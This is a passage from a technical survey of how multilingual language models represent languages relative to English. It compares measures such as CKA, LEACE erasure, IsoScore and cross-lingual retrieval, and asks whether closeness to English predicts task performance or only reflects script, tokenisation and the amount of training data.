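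Subtracting each language's mean still made the concepts much easier to tell apart. For words alone, the cosine distance between concepts was 1.15 times the distance between translations of the same concept before subtraction and 2.46 times after it. Subtracting a single mean for all languages raised the ratio to 1.76. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from moving the origin, which changes all cosines, and not from removing differences between languages.

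### Comparing structure without position

Some measures ignore the offset from the start. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors by their internal patterns of similarity. The researcher takes the same $n$ sentences in two languages and subtracts each language's mean. The next step is to make a table $K$ of the dot products between all pairs of sentences in the first language, and a table $M$ for the second. In its common linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

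$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the patterns match exactly. It stays the same if one language's vectors all shift by a fixed amount, rotate together or double in length.

Suppose three English sentences have the hidden states (5, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 8). A language with (2, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 8) for the same sentences has a CKA of 1 with English, even though it lies 3 units away. A language with (2, −1), (2, −3) and (2, −8) also has a CKA of 1, because a mirror image keeps every dot product. Subtracting the means would not make this mirrored language coincide with English. If the second coordinates are 3, 8 and 1, so that the sentences no longer correspond, CKA falls to 0.25. Because mismatched sentences can still score above zero, researchers compare the result with the score for a shuffled set.

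### Models that never shared a space

CKA can compare models that share only the structure of their data. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language with its own text and vocabulary. The distance between a hidden state in the English model and one in the French model is meaningless because each model learned its coordinates independently. Searching the French model for the nearest neighbour of an English sentence found the right translation 0.2% of the time.

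The internal structure nevertheless agreed. Across all 36 pairs of nine well-resourced languages, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for FLORES sentences matched with their translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones. English also agreed with four languages that usually count as low-resource, with a gap between matched and shuffled scores of 0.39 to 0.58 in the last layer. The middle layer gave similar results:

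| Language compared with English | CKA, matched | CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Northern Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Amharic has the smallest gap because its shuffled score is high. Its matched score is close to the others.

These four models had as much training text as the English one, about 1,000 megabytes after adjusting for how compactly each language expresses the same content. The experiment therefore shows that nothing about Swahili or Amharic prevents a model from learning a structure like that of English, but not that a model learns it from the small amount of Swahili in a typical multilingual collection. When Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text per language, agreement between the nine main languages rose at every step. The models trained on 100 and 1,000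 megabytes were also larger than the other two sets, so the rise from 10 to 100 megabytes reflects both more text and a larger model.

Zhou and colleagues needed only a rotation to connect the separate models. After they fitted it on a few thousand translated sentences, the nearest neighbour of a new sentence was the right translation 88.7% of the time. More flexible mappings brought the vectors closer together but found fewer translations. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the error left after rotation in layer 8 was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. Even so, for French the nearest neighbour was the right translation 98% of the time, because most of the error lay in directions that the target model hardly used. Vectors can therefore be far apart even when their meanings match almost perfectly.

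The rotated states also affected the second model's answers. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the English model's rotated state for one country into a German prompt about another, the inserted country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases. The same happened in about half of cases with a random vector, and in 98% with a state from the German model itself.

High CKA is still weaker evidence than the additive view needs, as the mirror-image example shows. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two artificial languages that shared abstract grammatical rules but had different words. The model developed similar structures for both. But when no training text mixed the two languages, a probe that read an abstract feature from one language largely failed on the other, however much text the model had seen. The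 shared information lay along different directions in the two languages, so subtracting the means could not have aligned it. Mixing the languages within sentences made the probe transfer. Doshi and colleagues also caution that CKA, which summarises all the sentences at once, is less reliable than measures based on near neighbours.

### Splitting hidden states into two parts

Newer methods remove directions instead of subtracting a separate mean for each language. LEACE, a technique for erasing a property from vectors, finds the smallest change that leaves every group with the same mean. It applies the same transformation to every vector, so it can process a text without knowing its language.

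Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, use LEACE in a method called CAROT. They fit LEACE to sentences in 12 languages and use it to split each hidden state into the language-specific part it removes and the shared part that remains. The mean hidden states of 12 languages can differ along at most 11 directions, so the language-specific part occupies at most 11 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. CAROT then matches each token with tokens of similar meaning in an English translation, moves its shared part toward theirs, and adds the language-specific part back.

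The split worked well on sentence averages. In the shared part, translations were more similar to each other than different sentences in the same language were. In the language-specific part, the averages for sentences in the same language pointed in almost the same direction regardless of meaning, as the additive view predicts.

Erasure with LEACE did not remove every trace of language. Yamamoto and colleagues fitted LEACE on one set of translated texts, applied it to FLORES+ sentences, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier still identified the 12 languages with roughly 50% to 80% accuracy. A linear classifier can do no better than guess when the groups it is trained on have equal means, so the languages' means on FLORES+ must still have differed after the erasure. The offset apparently varies with the kind of text, although the classifier may also have overfitted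 its small training set. For six languages that LEACE had not seen, accuracy stayed near 100%, so an offset estimated from one group of languages does not cover the rest.

Libovický and colleagues found a similar result with 73 languages. Subtracting each language's mean from the averaged vectors of multilingual BERT lowered language identification accuracy only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the exact means should have left a linear classifier with nothing to use, so the means they subtracted probably differed slightly from those of the classifier's sentences. Martins and Dunn's probes also suggest that even a small difference can be enough to identify a language.

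### The remainder and the amount of training text

For low-resource languages, the size of the remainder matters more than the size of the offset. If their remainder is no larger than French's, their distance from English is harmless too.

Doshi and colleagues tested this in their artificial languages with a measure called information imbalance, which is based on how highly each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language ranks among its neighbours in the other. The score is 0 when the nearest neighbours always match and about 1 when they are unrelated. Adding a fixed vector to all of a language's hidden states leaves these rankings unchanged, so the offset doesn't affect the score.

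With the total amount of training text held constant, the two languages became less alike as the share of the second one shrank. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to models learning local grammar rules first and abstract ones only after seeing enough text. On their account, a model that has seen little of a language never learns its abstract rules, which is where it resembles other languages. They point to the same pattern in a real multilingual model, where Acevedo and colleagues (2026) found that the neighbours of English sentences matched less closely with those of sentences in languages that have less text online.

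Together with the Goldfish results, this suggests that the remainder grows as training text becomes scarce. Other factors matter too. Among the 36 Goldfish pairs, where every language had the same amount of text, CKA correlated at −0.64 with the difference in syntax between the two languages and at −0.43 with how poorly the models predicted their own languages.

### Whether a model needs the offset

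An offset that can be removed may still be useful to the model. In Srivastav's experiments, Qwen 3.5-2B depended on the English–Chinese direction only in its last layer to keep answering in Chinese. Removing the direction from that layer made it answer mostly in English. Llama-3.2-1B also switched mostly to English when the direction was removed from its last layer, and the share of Chinese characters in its answers to Chinese prompts fell from 93% to 26%.

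In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used offsets to correct models that answer in the wrong language. They computed a vector for each language by taking its mean on FLORES-200 and subtracting the average of all the language means. They then added the requested language's vector to the hidden states and subtracted the prompt language's vector. On prompts such as a French question that asks for a German answer, this raised the share of Llama 3.1's output in the requested language from 33% to 94%. Omitting the correction from a single layer did the most harm when that layer was one of the first two or the last several, at least in Qwen 2.5. This fits Srivastav's finding that the mark is not needed in the middle layers.

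Sterz and colleagues also added a language's own vector to text in that language, which generally moves hidden states farther from English. Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by at most 0.4 points in five languages, and in Swahili it rose from 38.3% to 38.6%. If distance along the offset harmed processing, accuracy should have fallen, though the added vector may have been too short to have an effect. Switching languages had less consistent effects. When the prompt was in another language and asked for an answer in Swahili, the share of Llama's output in Swahili rose from 39% to 72%, but the share of correct Swahili answers fell from 22% to 13%. That share rose in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

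Removing the directions specific to a language can also make a model worse at that language. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that erasing the two directions most specific to Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the model's prediction error mainly in that language.

Moving hidden states toward English can similarly make a model less likely to answer in the language of the question. In Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments, adding half of the offset toward English at layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed accuracy on a reading test (74.5%, against 74.7% without the shift), but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 87.7% to 80.7%. With CAROT, which puts the language-specific part back, that share fell only to 85.3%. On a second test, which required short written answers, CAROT lowered the share more than the simple shift did, from 77.9% to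 72.7% rather than to 76.8%. Preserving the offset in one layer therefore does not guarantee an answer in the right language.

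## The case that cluster shape, script and training data distort the distance

Both views so far concern where a language lies relative to English. Languages also differ in how tightly their hidden states cluster, in their direction from English, and in which other languages lie nearby. Script, tokenisation, translation quality and the amount of training text may affect all of these. If so, two languages can be equally far from English for unrelated reasons, and a language can move up or down a ranking by distance even though the model handles it just as well as before.

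A short calculation shows how clustering alone changes a distance. Scale every hidden state to length 1, and let $c_L$ be the average cosine similarity between two random tokens of language $L$. A high value means that the language's hidden states point in similar directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the average direction of $L$ and that of English, the average cosine distance between a random token of $L$ and a random English token is

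$$1-\sqrt{c_L\,c_{en}}\,\cos\theta$$

Suppose $c_{en}$ is 0.3 and two languages both lie at 30 degrees from English. A language with $c_L=0.3$ has a distance of 0.74, and one with $c_L=0.6$ has a distance of 0.63. The second language appears closer to English only because its cluster is tighter. Cohen's *d* has the opposite bias. It divides the gap between two means by the spread, so a tighter language appears farther away.

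### Average cosine similarity and IsoScore

Meyer and Buys measured clustering in two ways. One is the average cosine similarity just described, which they estimated from 1,000 random pairs of tokens for each language and layer. Researchers often use it to measure anisotropy. A set of vectors is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction, and anisotropic if a few directions hold most of the variation.

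*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) showed that average cosine similarity does not measure the shape of a cluster of vectors. If a round ball of vectors lies far from the origin, all the vectors point roughly the same way and their average cosine is close to 1. Centering the ball on the origin brings the average close to 0 without changing the ball's shape. In GPT-2, the entries of the mean vector ranged from about −32 to 198, enough to make most of the vectors point in similar directions.

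IsoScore, their alternative and the second measure that Meyer and Buys used, ignores the mean. The calculation rotates the data onto its principal components and takes the variance along each one, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$. The published formula simplifies to

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

Here $k$ is the effective number of dimensions. If the variance is equal in five of nine dimensions and zero in the rest, $k$ is 5 and the score is 0.5. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a score of 0.01 corresponds to about 42 dimensions.

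A language can have a high average cosine similarity simply because its mean vector is long relative to the scatter around it. Subtracting each language's mean would therefore remove most differences in average cosine similarity between languages, but it would leave their IsoScores unchanged.

### Thirty languages in nine models

Meyer and Buys ran FLORES sentences in 30 languages through nine models. They ranked the languages by the amount of text each has in MADLAD-400 and correlated that ranking with each measure at every layer. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a language with more data always had lower similarity than one with less.

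| Model | Cosine, a quarter of the way through | Cosine, halfway | Cosine, final layer | IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.84 | −0.89 | −0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.90 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.76 | −0.85 | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.78 | −0.91 | −0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.58 | 0.70 |
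| Gemma 3 1B | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | −0.75 | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, languages with less training data cluster more tightly at all three depths, and in the final layer they also occupy fewer dimensions. Meyer and Buys call this representational degeneration and interpret it as a failure to use the model's full capacity.

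In the Gemma models, by contrast, languages with more data cluster more tightly a quarter of the way through, and the final-layer correlations are weak. With 30 languages, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than about 0.36, positive or negative, one time in twenty, so the final-layer figures for Gemma 3 12B could be noise. Meyer and Buys point out that Gemma has the best multilingual abilities of the three families. It also has a larger vocabulary and normalises its vectors both before and after each component of a layer, which may limit how much the vectors' angles change between layers.

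Strong rank correlations can also come from small differences. The differences in IsoScore between languages were hard to see on a graph, even where the correlation was above 0.8.

The sample makes it hard to attribute the pattern to data alone. The top two tiers consist of twelve European languages and Turkish, while the bottom three are all African languages. Of the African languages, only Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch, has close relatives in the top two tiers. Grammar, the quality of the FLORES translations and how the tokenizer splits words probably all vary with the amount of data.

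Tokenisation alone could produce tight clusters. The final hidden state determines the next token, and when the tokeniser breaks a language into short fragments, the same small set of tokens keeps recurring. The language's final hidden states might then cluster because fewer tokens are likely to come next, however well the model processes the text.

Amharic was an outlier. Its clustering did not match its amount of data, and its profile across the layers looked different from those of the other languages in its tier. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script, Ge'ez, which leaves it with no tokens in common with the other languages. The other 29 all use the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the relation between clustering and amount of data that held among them. But one outlier is weak evidence about the effect of script in general, especially as Amharic is also the only Semitic language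 in the sample.

### Training the clusters apart

Meyer and Buys also trained all nine models further on ten African languages, one language at a time. This tests the effect of data better, because the language, script and tokenizer stay the same while the amount of text grows. The average cosine similarity in the final layer fell by at most 0.105 in seven of the nine models and rose in the two larger Gemma models, while IsoScore hardly changed.

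Extra text therefore loosened the clusters slightly in most models, consistent with the correlations, but did not spread the variation over more dimensions. But the corpora were small. The largest, for Hausa, had under a billion characters, while each top-tier language has more than 200 billion in MADLAD-400.

In a second version of the experiment, they penalised tight clustering directly by adding the average cosine similarity of the final-layer vectors to the training loss:

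$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{average cosine similarity}$$

The setting $\lambda=1$ worked best in their trials. They tested the models on IrokoBench, a set of human-translated tests for African languages that covers logical inference, multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics. The table gives average scores for the five larger models.

| Model | Before further training | Ordinary further training | With the penalty | Change in cosine similarity with the penalty |
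|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | −0.18 |

The penalty changed the geometry far more than ordinary training did, but it added at most 0.4 points to the average score. Qwen3 8B had the largest drop in similarity and gained 0.1 points. The clearest improvements were in mathematics, where Gemma 3 12B rose from 15.6% to 16.5% when given no worked examples. Models of 3 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing. A separate penalty on low IsoScore raised IsoScore as intended, but the average score stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training in every model.

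If tight clustering in the final layer were a major cause of poor performance, such large changes should have helped more. The clustering looks more like a side effect of whatever makes these languages difficult. However, the tests may have been too hard to show a benefit, since many inference and multiple-choice scores were close to chance. The penalty also applied only to the final layer and left the others almost unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about clustering in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for the distance from English.

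### Why Li and colleagues saw the opposite

Li and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their density plot of distances from English, the hidden states for English and Chinese are "much more densely clustered" than those for other languages. They attribute this to the large amount of English and Chinese training text. Meyer and Buys found that high-resource languages are more dispersed, but they tested Qwen3 and did not include Chinese. The two findings therefore conflict directly only over English, and even there both can be true.

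The studies probably sampled different tokens. Meyer and Buys drew random tokens from whole sentences, so their measure reflects how much hidden states vary between nouns, verbs, punctuation and other tokens. Li and colleagues build their steering vectors from the last token of each answer to a mathematics problem. If their plot also uses last-token hidden states, the spread of the English ones depends on how uniformly the English answers end. A model may end almost every English answer the same way but sometimes break off or change language in Swahili. The final English tokens would then cluster tightly, even if English tokens in general were widely spread.

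The plot also shows only one direction. Suppose English has a variance of 0.25 along the plotted axis and 1 in each of 99 other directions, while Swahili has 4 along the axis and 0.25 in each of the others. The English peak would be four times narrower than the Swahili one, even though the total variance is about 99 for English and 29 for Swahili.

Even in the full space, tightness by distance differs from tightness by angle. If a language's mean has length $\|\mu\|$ and its total variance is $S$, the average cosine similarity is roughly

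$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+S}$$

The result is 0.33 for English, with $\|\mu\|^2=50$ and $S=100$, and 0.5 for Swahili, with $\|\mu\|^2=200$ and $S=200$. English has half the variance of Swahili, so its hidden states lie closer together, but they are more dispersed by the measure Meyer and Buys used.

Finally, the remark may mean that the English and Chinese curves lie near each other, rather than that each curve is narrow. Running both measures on the same tokens from the same model would show which explanation applies.

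### Languages near other languages

A distance from English doesn't include direction, so two languages equally far from English may lie next to each other or on opposite sides of it.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, plotted the hidden states of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, to look for groups among 31 languages in FLORES-200. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Before the first layer and after the last, languages clustered by resource level and linguistic features. Halfway through the model, many of the clusters overlapped, including those of languages with little in common, such as Chinese and French. Most of the overlap was between high-resource languages, while some other languages stayed apart.

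t-SNE plots can misrepresent how far apart languages are. t-SNE works out which points are likely to be neighbours, then arranges the points on the page so that the neighbours match. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged. Suppose points lie 1 unit apart within a language and 2 units apart between languages. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The languages are now barely separate, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same plot. t-SNE also cannot show that one point lies much farther out than all the others.

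A gap on a t-SNE plot is therefore weak evidence of a large gap in the model. This matters for the view that distance is a sign of weaker processing, because Li and colleagues say a t-SNE plot led them to move other languages toward English.

Wilie and colleagues supported their plots with a measure that does not depend on how the plots are drawn. For each dimension of the hidden state, they calculated the correlation between its values for the same sentences in two languages, then averaged over all dimensions. A fixed offset between the languages does not affect the correlation. Pairs of high-resource languages correlated most strongly, and correlations were also higher within language families and regions. These effects are hard to separate because most of the high-resource languages in the sample are Indo-European, as Wilie and colleagues acknowledge.

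Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, found language-family structure in a narrower sample of four Germanic and four Romance languages. They worked mainly with a model's output vectors instead of its hidden states. For each pair of languages, they averaged the differences between the vectors of words and their translations to get a direction. After they rescaled the space so that the vocabulary varied equally in every direction, most directions from pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular to each other. The exceptions tended to involve related languages.

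They also report that the four Germanic languages form the corners of a simplex, which for four points is a tetrahedron. This is unsurprising, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The finding that closely related languages occupy neighbouring corners is more informative. If hidden states follow the same pattern, Dutch will lie nearer to English than Italian does partly because Dutch and English are both Germanic, regardless of the model's ability in Dutch or Italian. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so shared spellings may explain some of the closeness.

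### Nine African languages in Gemma 4

If low-resource languages as a group lay far from English, African languages should stand apart from other languages. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) tested nine African languages in Gemma 4 31B, with Danish, Finnish and Quechua for comparison. Said and Shock made 1,628 English sentences by placing the names of 44 cities, languages, foods and landmarks into templates, and had Gemini 3 Pro translate the sentences.

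They compared the hidden states with those for English in several ways. In one test, they trained a probe on English sentences to recognise which of the four types of thing a sentence was about, then applied it unchanged to other languages and to names it had not seen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In another, they took the average difference between the hidden states for sentences about African and Western subjects, and measured the angle between this direction in English and in the other language. The third, orthogonal Procrustes, centres the two languages' hidden states, finds the rotation that best fits one set to the other, and scores the fit from 0 to 1. The table gives some of the results at layer 19 of 60.

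| Language | Accuracy of the English probe | Angle from English | Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 26° | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 61% | 75° | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 55% | 42° | 0.69 |
| Amharic | 54% | 54° | 0.75 |
| Quechua | 51% | 51° | 0.50 |
| Hausa | 44% | 69° | 0.68 |
| Wolof | 38% | 50° | 0.58 |
| Yoruba | 26% | 76° | 0.60 |

The African languages do not form a separate group on these measures. Swahili scores higher than Finnish on the probe and the Procrustes measure, while Yoruba is at chance level on the probe. The measures also rank individual languages differently. Swahili is second only to Danish on two of them but has nearly the largest angle in the table. Quechua has the lowest Procrustes score, yet the probe works about twice as well on Quechua as on Yoruba.

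Amharic does well on the probe and the Procrustes score, so a language written in a different script is not necessarily far from English. But the Procrustes scores may be too high. Said and Shock fitted the rotation to about 1,300 sentences in 5,376 dimensions and scored it on the same sentences, so the fit could be good partly by chance.

When Said and Shock compared the languages with each other instead of with English, they found a regional group. At layer 19, the direction from Western to African subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between two African languages, but only 0.35 between an African language and one of the other three. Comparisons with English alone would not have shown this. The result concerns one contrast in meaning, and the translations may have contributed to it, since no human had independently checked them. Said and Shock also caution that their design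 cannot separate the effects of training resources from those of tokenisation and translation quality.

### Separating script from language

Writing the same sentence in two scripts isolates the effect of script. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared native-script and romanised versions of 900 Hindi and Arabic sentences in Llama-3.1-8B. In later layers, the cosine similarity between the two versions fell, and a probe's accuracy in telling them apart rose from near chance to near perfect. The low accuracy in early layers is surprising, because probes in other studies identified languages almost perfectly after the first layer. Still, script alone creates a distance between sentences with the same words and meaning.

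The offset between English and languages such as Hindi, Greek and Thai probably includes a component for non-Latin writing in general. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states between native and Latin script over Hindi and Arabic, then added it to the hidden states for other languages. In most cases the model switched to Latin script, even from Cyrillic, Greek and Thai.

Two further studies seem to disagree about how much script matters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, identified the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that respond mainly to one language. Romanised and native-script text activated largely different sets of these neurons, with an overlap typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The romanised text had almost no overlap with English, so Latin letters did not bring it closer to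 English. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the sets much less than changing the script did.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne decomposed hidden states from five Gemma 3 models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state by the few features active in it, out of 65,536. The overlap between the active features of two sentences, on the same scale, was as follows:

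| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase in two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features less than changing the wording did, since paraphrases in the same script and language overlapped by about 0.54. The overlap across scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The test used only 30 sets of sentences.

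The studies disagree partly because they counted different units. Verma and colleagues counted only neurons tied to a particular language, which leaves out neurons that languages share, while Karne counted every active feature. How familiar the text was to the models may explain more. Both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, but Verma and colleagues romanised their text with software, which can produce spellings that a model has rarely seen. Their comparison therefore changes the script and the amount of relevant training text at once.

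### Controls for the other causes

Serbian is a good control for script, but changing the script also changes the tokens. Karne kept the number of tokens similar in the two scripts, which removes one difference. To isolate tokenisation, a researcher could split English sentences into shorter tokens than usual and measure how far their hidden states move from those of the same sentences tokenised normally. The language, script and meaning would stay the same. If English split this way lies as far from normal English as Yoruba does, tokenisation would be enough to explain Yoruba's distance.

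To control for translation quality, researchers need sentences that native speakers have checked and a baseline distance. Karne's paraphrases show that rewording a sentence changes its representation considerably even within one language, so the distance between an English sentence and its English paraphrase is a reasonable minimum for a perfect translation. Researchers could also add errors to good German translations, at the rate found in translations into a low-resource language, and measure how much farther German moves from English.

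Data volume is the hardest cause to isolate in existing models, because the amount of text available for a language correlates with many other factors. Training new models avoids this problem. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made two "languages" out of English by giving every token a duplicate with a different ID, so the two had the same grammar and meaning and translated into each other exactly. They trained small models on 1.2 billion tokens and varied only the share of each language.

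When the two languages had equal shares of the training text, the vectors for matching tokens were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. When one language had 90% of the text and the other 10%, the similarity rose to 0.28, and hidden states for matching texts also became more alike. The language with less text was therefore closer to the other than it was with an equal share. If scarce data simply increased distance, it would have been farther away.

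By contrast, the artificial languages of Doshi and colleagues became less alike as one of them grew rarer. Those languages had no word-for-word match, and the measure excluded any fixed offset. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. When Schäfer and colleagues tested English and French, the rarer language still benefited from the more common one, but they could not establish that the imbalance itself was the cause.

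## Does closeness to English predict task performance?

All three views are consistent with higher test scores for languages close to English. They differ on the reason, and therefore on which measures should predict performance.

| View | Across languages | Within one language |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker processing | Closer languages score higher, even with equal amounts of training text | The model answers closer sentences correctly more often |
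| Removable mark | The offset predicts nothing, but the remainder may | The remainder may predict correct answers |
| By-product | Closeness and scores rise together because both depend on training text, script and tokenisation | Little or no relation, unless the same causes vary between sentences |

A language-level test gives each language one closeness score and one accuracy, then correlates the two across languages. An item-level test stays within one language and compares how close to English the questions are that the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The two tests can give different results. If German has an average similarity to English of 0.9 and an accuracy of 90%, and Swahili has 0.5 and 40%, closeness predicts accuracy across the two languages, even if correctly and incorrectly answered questions are equally close to English within each.

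All sentences in a language share the same offset, so differences between items come mostly from what is left after subtracting it. An item-level test can therefore provide evidence against the by-product view, but it can hardly distinguish between the other two views.

### What training text alone can produce

Let $r_{cd}$ be the correlation between closeness and the amount of training text, and $r_{ad}$ the correlation between accuracy and the amount of training text. If training text were the only link, closeness and accuracy would correlate at $r_{cd}\,r_{ad}$. The partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for training text:

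$$r_{ca\cdot d} = \frac{r_{ca}-r_{cd}\,r_{ad}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cd}^2)(1-r_{ad}^2)}}$$

Suppose closeness to English and task accuracy correlate at 0.90. If each also correlates at 0.95 with the amount of training text, their partial correlation controlling for training text is about zero. If those two correlations are 0.85 instead, the partial correlation is 0.64. Such values are realistic, since Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for translation.

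Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, found an average correlation of 0.90 between closeness to English and task accuracy across nine models, two parallel datasets and three multiple-choice tests, one of which covered 116 languages. Their closeness score is the share of sentence pairs in which a sentence and its English translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. With 100 sentences, random vectors would score about 0.5%. High-resource languages had higher scores, but the researchers did not hold the amount of training text constant. Two of the three tests were machine-translated, so poor translation may have lowered accuracy in low-resource languages.

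The comparison with raw cosine similarity is more informative. For Gemma 1 7B, reading comprehension correlated at 0.93 with the retrieval score and at 0.77 with the average cosine between translations. For Llama 1 7B, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.65. In both models, languages with a high cosine between translations also had a high cosine between unrelated sentences, with a correlation above 0.9. Raw cosine therefore depends heavily on how tightly all the sentences cluster. A shared offset affects retrieval much less, so retrieval's stronger correlation with reading comprehension fits the removable-mark view better than the idea that total distance matters.

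Predicting task performance also requires knowing how well the model does in English. Kargaran and colleagues estimate accuracy in another language by multiplying the closeness score by the model's English accuracy. Llama 2 had higher closeness scores than OLMo, a model trained mainly on English, but it was weaker in English, so the two had comparable results in other languages.

### Classification and reading in 44 languages

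Al Ali and colleagues tested how well 27 closeness scores tracked performance on two tasks, using base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The first task was to sort texts into seven topics, with instructions in English. The second was a reading test entirely in the language under study. The best score for each model correlated with topic classification at 0.68 to 0.98 and with reading at 0.70 to 0.97. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from choosing the best of 27 scores after seeing the results.

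The table shows three of the measures in the base models, all with position-weighted averages. Neuron-wise correlation is the dimension-by-dimension measure that Wilie and colleagues used.

| Task and model | Raw cosine | Retrieval | Neuron-wise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Topics, Gemma 3 12B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Topics, Ministral 3 14B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
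| Reading, Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reading, Gemma 3 12B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Reading, Ministral 3 14B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Both alternatives predicted reading scores better than raw cosine in all three models, but raw cosine best predicted topic scores in two of them. The advantage that Kargaran and colleagues found therefore depends on the task. It also depends on the pooling method, since with a plain average, the raw cosine for Qwen3-14B correlated with topic scores at only 0.21.

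Amharic may account for part of the high correlations in Ministral, which scored far lower on it than on other languages. If closeness and accuracy were unrelated in 43 languages, and a 44th lay ten standard deviations below their mean on both, the correlation across all 44 would be 0.69. A rank correlation, or a second calculation without Amharic, would show how much Amharic affects the result.

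Al Ali and colleagues measured closeness on FLORES, and the topic test also consists of FLORES sentences, with labels added. A mistranslated sentence can lie farther from its English original and be harder to classify. Translation errors like those Taguchi and colleagues found could therefore strengthen the correlation even if the model processed every language equally well.

### Translation and the role of English

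Translation involves two languages, so closeness to English may not be the relevant quantity. For a translation from Swahili into Thai, a researcher can measure how close either language is to English, or how close the two are to each other.

Al Ali and colleagues first scored translations with chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. These scores aren't comparable between target languages, so the researchers compared source languages for one target at a time. Qwen3-14B's base version, for example, averaged 59.4 into English and 19.5 into Chinese, partly because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter. The source language's closeness to English correlated with translation quality at 0.63 to 0.88, depending on the model, and its closeness to the target language correlated at 0.43 to 0.81. Closeness to English was the better predictor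 in five of six models.

To compare all language pairs at once, they used a second score. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$ of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)\bigr]$$

This measures how much more probable the translation becomes when the model sees the source. They then weighted the three closeness scores so that their average best predicted this increase. The direct closeness of source and target received a weight of at most 12%, but at least 84% for seven pairs of closely related languages, such as Czech and Slovak.

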